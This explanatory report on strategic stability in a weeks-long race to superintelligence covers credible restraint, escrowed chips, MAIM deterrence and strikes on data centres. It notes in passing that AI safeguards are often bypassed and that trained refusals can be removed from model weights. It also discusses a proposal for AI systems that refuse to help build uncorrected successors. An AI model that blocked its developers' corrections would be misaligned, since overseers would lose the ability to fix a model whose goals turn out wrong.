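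The size of the penalty needed also depends on how much a leader values additional resources once it already has a lot. The research group Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two powers with equal chances of dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree on 5,000 each. If both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, they would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which makes the deal far better for both.

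The same preferences would make the deal easier to keep. A leader that broke it would only double its resources, so a 7.5% risk of failing and being left with 1 unit would be enough to deter it. It would take a 50% risk to deter a leader that valued every unit equally. But even a cautious leader gains by breaking the deal if it is certain to succeed.

### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible, whereas a costly signal only gives the United States more to lose by it. If the rival were sure the guarantee would hold, it would not matter how strong the United States became or who was in charge. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lacked certain capabilities, such as designing superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or that they would refuse to use these capabilities even when their operators told them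 to.

Nobody can yet build an AI that reliably refuses prohibited requests, and users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. The rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Inspecting a system once would not be enough, because anyone who has its weights can easily remove its trained refusals. Even a system that never designed a weapon could contribute to research that someone else used to build one.

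The guarantee would also have to carry over to every successor the AI helped design. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. They recognize that this is dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this feature would deliberately stop them. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

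### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest start with measures that need no new technology. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI to behave. The United States already promised to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter, so this would extend an existing commitment to AI systems. It would be a useful signal even if the government could easily get around it, but it would be a foreclosure guarantee only if it bound every American system.

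Researchers have proposed building controls into chips that could enforce some limits on what an AI can do, but they say these controls might still need "several years" of development.

The government could also make it harder for a few officials to order an attack. It could appoint people with a record of restraint, require audits whenever someone removed an AI's safeguards, and give Congress more information about secret weapons derived from AI. Patell and Guest think a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force could raise the political cost of a first strike. But a law worded like a 2014 bill, which covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, might not cover a software attack that disabled a rival overnight. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action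 begins, but exceptions to this rule could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

The more speculative proposals try to make the penalty large enough. In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its word. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest permanently keeping AI chips that Americans use remotely in a country outside US control. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recapture them, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

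As its lead grew, the leader would have to put most of its chips in escrow. Suppose that capability is proportional to the number of chips, and that the host destroys the chips it holds as soon as the leader attacks. With the promised share of 0.65 and a war cost of 0.10, the leader would keep its word only if its chance of winning was 75% or less, meaning that it was at most three times as capable as the rival after losing those chips. On 15 March, when the leader is four times as capable, it would need a quarter of its chips abroad. On 21 March, when it is 22 times as capable, it would need about 86% abroad.

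Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that switches off when it enters the rival's airspace. Patell and Guest think such geographical limits would be easier to agree on, because the weapon has to determine only where it is, not who started the war. A cyberweapon has no comparable border to check. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal and be impossible for either side to trick into firing or staying locked.

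Automatic degradation would instead punish the United States if it struck first, for example by cutting power to important military data centres. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival might exploit an automatic penalty by faking evidence of an attack to shut down American systems. Patell and Guest say that such mechanisms are far outside what governments would now consider, and that the United States might be right to refuse them.

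The table below compares these measures in a race of weeks. Patell and Guest cite the time estimate for hardware limits, and the other times are rough guesses.

| Measure | Time needed without preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge or new model specification | Days | The government can reverse it just as fast |
| New officials and internal rules | Weeks | The rival may not see whether officials follow them |
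| Law on first strikes | Months | It may not cover short or covert attacks |
| Chips in escrow | Weeks if the chips are already abroad, otherwise much longer | The leader must give up control of most of its chips |
| Hardware limits | Several years | They do not restrict ordinary chips |
| Active shields and automatic degradation | Probably years | Either side may deceive them |

With a 21-day lead, a government that started on 1 March could finish only the measures that are easiest to undo. The escrow arrangement is the most likely exception, if American companies already had large data centres in a suitable country and had negotiated the terms beforehand.

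### Agreement before deployment

An older proposal would have states negotiate before either deploys advanced AI. They would agree on what a system could be used for, and not to deploy it until its developers could show it was aligned. Most governments would accept medical research or clean energy. Fundamental physics would be more contentious because it can lead to new weapons, and even deflecting asteroids has military uses.

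The rival would need a way to check that the leading state was keeping its promise. It might inspect the training data or receive advance notice of large training runs. The two states could also each hold one of two keys needed to start certain computations, like the locks on nuclear weapons that require two people. A two-key lock is stronger than a promise because the rival can refuse permission, but it works only if every computer that matters has one.

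In the proposal's scenario, a state had two years' warning of its rival's system. With three weeks, the parties might not agree on a list of uses, let alone install the locks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore sets its limits much earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI, track the chips, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. If the agreement worked, neither side would gain overwhelming power, so neither would have to trust the other with it.

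Forethought also favours making a deal early. In its example, both powers accept an even split only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of dominance. If the leader's chance of dominance equalled its chance of winning a war in the March example, it would stop accepting an even split around 20 March. Forethought mainly proposes enforcing a deal by letting both sides grow in step and punish each other for small violations. This requires that each side can see what the other is doing and that no single violation is decisive. The second condition would be very hard to meet while the leader's capability was doubling every few days.

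China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a more modest version. When one country's new model passes a defined threshold, the two countries would observe a "defensive catch-up period". China would accept the same rule if its models moved ahead. In the March example, the rival's defence is not ready until 1 April, so this period would have to last 31 days from when the leader first has superintelligence. The leader would have to give up its best chance to strike, and the rival would have to trust it to do so.

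### When the rival is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if adversaries were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to trample them. It might still be possible with technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work. Real adversaries are likely to be less sure, so several weak measures together might be enough.

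Under the ten-day numbers, the rival should attack if it puts the chance of being trampled above about 29%. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The overall chance is 34%, so the rival attacks. If pledges and new laws reduced the chance that the United States would misuse its advantage to 55%, the overall chance would fall to 27% and the rival would wait. But if the rival was certain that AI can provide a decisive advantage and that the United States would gain it, the same measures would leave the overall chance at 55%, and the rival would still attack.

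Reassurance could also backfire, because a government that suddenly restricted its AI weapons might convince others that it was close to having them. If the measures reduced the last figure to 55% but raised the first two to 80%, the overall chance would be 35%, slightly worse than before. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the benefits probably outweigh it, since new rules on secret weapons are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near. Their argument is more plausible years before a decisive advantage than in the last weeks of a race, when any announcement would attract attention.

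A rival may also expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case it needs the promise to hold only until it catches up or finds some other protection. In the March example, this would be 1 April. An escrow lasting a few months could cover that period, and the leader might agree to it more readily than to a permanent one. If the gap kept widening, the rival would need a promise with no end date.

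Patell and Guest point out that adversaries who know the United States can make believable promises may pressure it to make other commitments. A demand to respect sovereignty might be reasonable, but a rival could use the same threat of war to demand much more.

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China both promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. This would bind the side tempted to strike as well as the side that is ahead. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the promises as a starting point for other measures. He relies more on making AI infrastructure hard to destroy. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give each side time to see whether the other keeps its promise. Neither side would have that time in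 a race that a few weeks could decide.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published five months before Patell and Guest's paper, argues that assurances cannot work because states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and they would rather rely on the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest reply that this argument ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Their model supports Hendrycks and Khoja where the rival is certain of American dominance and no penalty is large enough, but not where the rival has serious doubts.

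## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the rival's threat to strike first

A rival that doubts the leader's promises can threaten to wreck the leader's project before the leader has to keep them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal published in March 2025, relies partly on this threat. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

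Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They think states should accept this openly and keep it stable. If the deterrent works, nobody has to sabotage anything, because a leader that believes the threat slows down. The balance of power then stays roughly where it is, and the rival never has to choose between fighting now and fighting later on worse terms.

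### From observation to escalation

Each state first spies on the other's projects for signs of a bid for dominance, above all for AI that is improving itself with little human help. A state that sees such signs can warn its rival. If the rival continues, the state can escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to general war.

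Oscar Delaney examined the proposal for IAPS. He ranks possible attacks by severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, and expects a state to be much less willing to use the more severe ones. He thinks China would start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate before a war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence drew much of the early criticism. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a single unmistakable event, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. Mutual assured destruction also threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to make the project itself fail. According to Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the analogy was always loose and that the argument does not depend on it.

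Delaney restates the argument as three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gives his own probability for each:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

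Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. Lowering each probability by ten points would give 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate. His estimate covers takeoffs of many speeds, and a lead of a few weeks makes several of the steps harder.

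### Seeing the breakthrough in time

Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A much faster takeoff might surprise China, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He expects American companies' security to be too weak to stop Chinese spies from following their technical progress. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might see the evidence and misread it. It is also much harder to predict how a new technology will change the balance of power than to find out that it exists.

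In the March example, the leader has a superintelligence on 1 March and an attack ready on 15 March. Suppose the rival needs ten days to notice, a week for its analysts to agree on what they are seeing, three days for its leaders to decide and another week to prepare. Its sabotage would arrive on 28 March, thirteen days after the leader became able to strike. Preparing in advance would save the last week, but the sabotage would still be six days late.

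The rival could react to an earlier sign instead. In the example, the leader has a quarter of its 1 March capability on 28 December, 77 days before its attack is ready. But its capability then takes 42 days to double, compared with ten and a half days on 1 March. If the rival sets an early limit, it has time to act but very little evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Delaney adds that the leader could avoid any single alarming event by adding computers and enlarging its training runs a little at a time. But he also argues that a threat can deter without a precise limit. A Russian pilot does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot him down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never shoot. That kind of deterrence works over years of small intrusions, in which each side learns how the other reacts, while two projects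 three weeks apart may get only one chance to learn this.

Michael Mazarr, who criticised the proposal with two RAND colleagues, doubts that intelligence about the other side's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. A simple calculation supports his doubt about reliability. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion has begun, and its analysts would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where one has begun and 10% of cases where none has. After an alarm, the chance that an explosion has begun is only 47%. To raise that chance to 90%, analysts would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1%.

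Mild sabotage requires less certainty than bombing. A government that would never bomb a data centre on a 47% chance might still disrupt one training run. But a mild attack might barely slow the leader, who would then know that the rival was watching.

### Whether sabotage takes longer to repair than the lead

Delaney's six-month test is strict for a race this close, because a 21-day delay would bring the leader level with its rival. The damage needed to cause that delay depends heavily on the date.

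The table assumes that the leader's research speed is proportional to the number of computers it has left and that it cannot replace the ones it has lost in time. Without interference, the leader reaches its ceiling on 21 March.

| Date of sabotage | Days of work left at full speed | Delay if the leader loses half its computers | Loss that would erase the 21-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 41 | 41 days | 34% |
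| 1 March | 20 | 20 days | 51% |
| 15 March | 6 | 6 days | 78% |
| 20 March | 1 | 1 day | 95% |

An attack on 8 February would delay the leader seven times as long as the same attack on 15 March. Sabotage is therefore most useful early, when the rival is least sure that it is necessary. The attack would also leave the leader with fewer computers to run the AI it already has. The table omits this effect, which would matter even after 21 March.

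Experts disagree about whether a state could do that much damage. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that AI computing is currently concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, although the United States might move it underground or spread training across many sites. Both could be right if most computers for the most advanced training were at a few sites, while those for running finished models were at hundreds.

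Sabotage could also delay the leader without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American training runs, or just claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust its own models for military work. A week spent checking its system would use up a third of a three-week lead. A false claim could be enough to cause that delay, though a leader that suspected a bluff might skip the checks.

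Even successful sabotage may only change which side is ahead. If the leader loses six months and the rival keeps working, the rival ends up 159 days ahead, and the former leader has a strong reason to retaliate in kind. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacks American projects while racing ahead itself. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier to get the United States to agree to slow down.

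That is more plausible for a rival years behind than for one that expects to catch up in three weeks. A mutual slowdown would also need inspections. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a country's military and commercial secrets.

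### Deterring the leader or provoking it

Whether the threat stops the leader from racing depends on the leader's alternatives. In this example, a leader that races without interference gets 0.86, its war value at its peak in March. The other two payoffs are hypothetical. If the rival's sabotage succeeds, the two sides are level after a damaging clash, and the leader gets 0.40. A joint slowdown gives the leader 0.60.

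The leader should accept the slowdown if it thinks sabotage has more than about a 57% chance of succeeding. Delaney's probabilities imply a 42% chance that China both fears American superintelligence and acts effectively against it, which would not be enough. But if the clash could lead to nuclear war, which the leader values at −1, a 14% chance of war would deter the leader.

To stop the leader, the rival must also threaten sabotage before 15 March, when the leader's attack will be ready. From then on, the leader can strike for a payoff of 0.70, which is better than the 0.60 it would get by slowing down. If the leader expects no sabotage before that date, the threat can only affect when it attacks. Waiting until 21 March would be worth 0.86 without sabotage and 0.40 with it, so a leader that put the chance of sabotage in those six days above 35% would do better to attack on 15 March. A credible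 threat then makes the outcome worse, because a leader that might have waited, and perhaps found a settlement, attacks six days sooner.

A leader that expected nuclear retaliation would not value a strike at 0.70. So the threat of sabotage is more dangerous between two companies or two AI systems that have nothing comparable than between states with secure nuclear forces.

The leader can respond to the threat without attacking by hiding its work, protecting its computers or speeding up, each of which leaves the rival less time to act. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller describes three approaches to preventing such attacks. A state can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival and reward it for holding back. He counts attacking the rival's means of attack as protection, and warns that doing this could start a major war between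 the United States and China.

Protection does little to deter an attack that takes few resources. Mueller notes that a state has little reason to refrain from such an attack even if it will almost certainly fail. If a cyberattack uses resources worth a thousandth of the stakes and has a 5% chance of gaining the rival a tenth of the stakes, it is worth trying. It would not be worth trying if there were also a 5% chance that the leader would identify the attacker and impose a loss of a tenth of the stakes. This is why Mueller considers better means of identifying attackers unequivocally desirable.

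Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both the protection of its AI projects and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states keep their projects open to sabotage, for example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might want the United States to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in. Opponents of MAIM should want hardened data centres and a public promise of severe retaliation.

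When the rival is only weeks behind, the leader's deliberate vulnerability might not last. A leader that had left its computers exposed until 1 March could use its new superintelligence to secure them within days, ending the rival's threat just when the rival needed it most. The leader has the same reason to break a promise to stay vulnerable as to break a promise of a fair share.

### Disagreement about the risk of war

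Fearon doubts that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power or build a perfect defence against its weapons, which gives the rival a reason not to resort to sabotage. In the RAND collection, he gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States cannot invade it, despite being superior in almost every kind of weapon. If China's nuclear forces would still protect it from an American superintelligence, China would not face the near-total loss of power that MAIM assumes.

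He compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more. This supports the MAIM argument in one respect, because a government that fears for its survival would bid more than one that only wants to stay ahead. Delaney likewise thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance.

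Fearon's argument is most reassuring over a period of years. In three weeks, an unprepared state could adopt few of the countermeasures he relies on, and he accepts that faster progress could cause more panic. Turning an AI's ideas into working weapons takes time, which would protect a rival from most new weapons during a race of weeks, but not from sabotage through software.

As Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so China might attack even if Fearon is right. But beliefs could also prevent an attack. China might be content to let the United States build AGI first if it expected to copy the technology quickly and use it better, or if it doubted that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that economies and armies will need more than a few years to absorb it. He is therefore describing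 a slower race than the one in March.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They take rapid technical progress as given and ask how governments would respond. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

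The March example suggests one reason the leader may be more likely to strike. The rival has to act on a forecast, whereas a leader that has reached its plateau knows what its system can do and that its odds will only get worse. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the usual account of MAIM, in which the trailing state does the sabotage, leaves out the more likely attacker. Sabotage by the leader would also come when the rival was least able to respond.

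Their low estimate concerns war, and sabotage need not lead to war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, deals more broadly with pressures for preventive military action. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Import AI added that this creates a problem for anyone who advises governments, because officials need to understand what AI may do, but the better they understand it, the more reason they may see to attack. MAIM also needs officials to believe in superintelligence, since a leader will not fear sabotage from a rival that considers it science fiction.

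Others think the danger is serious. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, because a government would race only if it thought superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and a rival that thought the same would have a strong reason to attack before the race was over. Delaney's 60% estimate that the United States would back down leaves a 40% chance that it would not.

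The two groups disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because they are estimating different things. Katzke and Futerman start with governments that believe superintelligence is near and decisive. Burdette and Demelash give an overall probability, which includes the cases where governments do not believe this or see no attack that would work. If, hypothetically, there is a 10% chance that leaders will come to believe it in time and a 30% chance that they will then go to war, the overall risk is 3%, which someone could call low. But if a government came to believe it after watching its rival's AI double in ability in a week, the risk of war would be 30%.

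In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt MAIM on different grounds. Given the obstacles that Rendall and colleagues list, a threat of cyberattacks is believable but weak, while a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is strong but hard to believe. A very short lead eases this problem slightly, because a weak attack might delay the leader by three weeks even if it could never delay it by six months.

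### Strikes on data centres in 2026

The country in the lead may also consider using force. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the United States, which is ahead, to prepare to use force if China overtook it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

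According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes wrote that if China was close to AGI or had achieved it, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. He said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. They would also have to weigh the risk of a general war.

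This planning could remove some of the delay in the March example. A government that had already decided what evidence it needed might save the week analysts spend arguing and the week it takes to prepare. But China could read the same recommendation, and if it expected an American strike as it approached AGI, it would have more reason to hide its progress and perhaps to attack first.

Stokes, in a report for CNAS, does not assume that the first country to develop AGI will dominate. A state would have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which Stokes says might sometimes be unworkable. Stokes also doubts that AGI is yet the main goal of AI research in China. The report divides the race into four phases: both states pursuing AGI, one on the verge of it, one possessing it, and both possessing it. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can see exactly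 when AGI arrives. If the phases are applied to superintelligence instead of AGI, the third phase in the March example would last only from 1 to 22 March.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that striking Chinese data centres over what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection is strongest against strikes before AGI exists, when the United States would be surest that a strike would do harm and least sure that it would help.

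In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, the newspaper reported. Delaney had earlier argued that one weakness of MAIM was that attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behaviour, though he thought such norms could change quickly. The Gulf attacks weaken that objection.

The attacks are weaker evidence that MAIM would work. Iran has no nuclear weapons, it was already in a conflict with the United States, and it hit commercial facilities in third countries, not the training sites of a rival on the verge of a breakthrough. The attacks fit Mueller's warning that states may attack AI facilities in wars that have nothing to do with AI. Such attacks could be dangerous in a fast takeoff, because a government that lost data centres in a regional war might conclude that its rival was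 trying to take away its lead.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After the two met again in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could help a government find out within hours whether an unexplained malfunction was an accident. It would help less if the other side had caused the malfunction and wanted to hide it.
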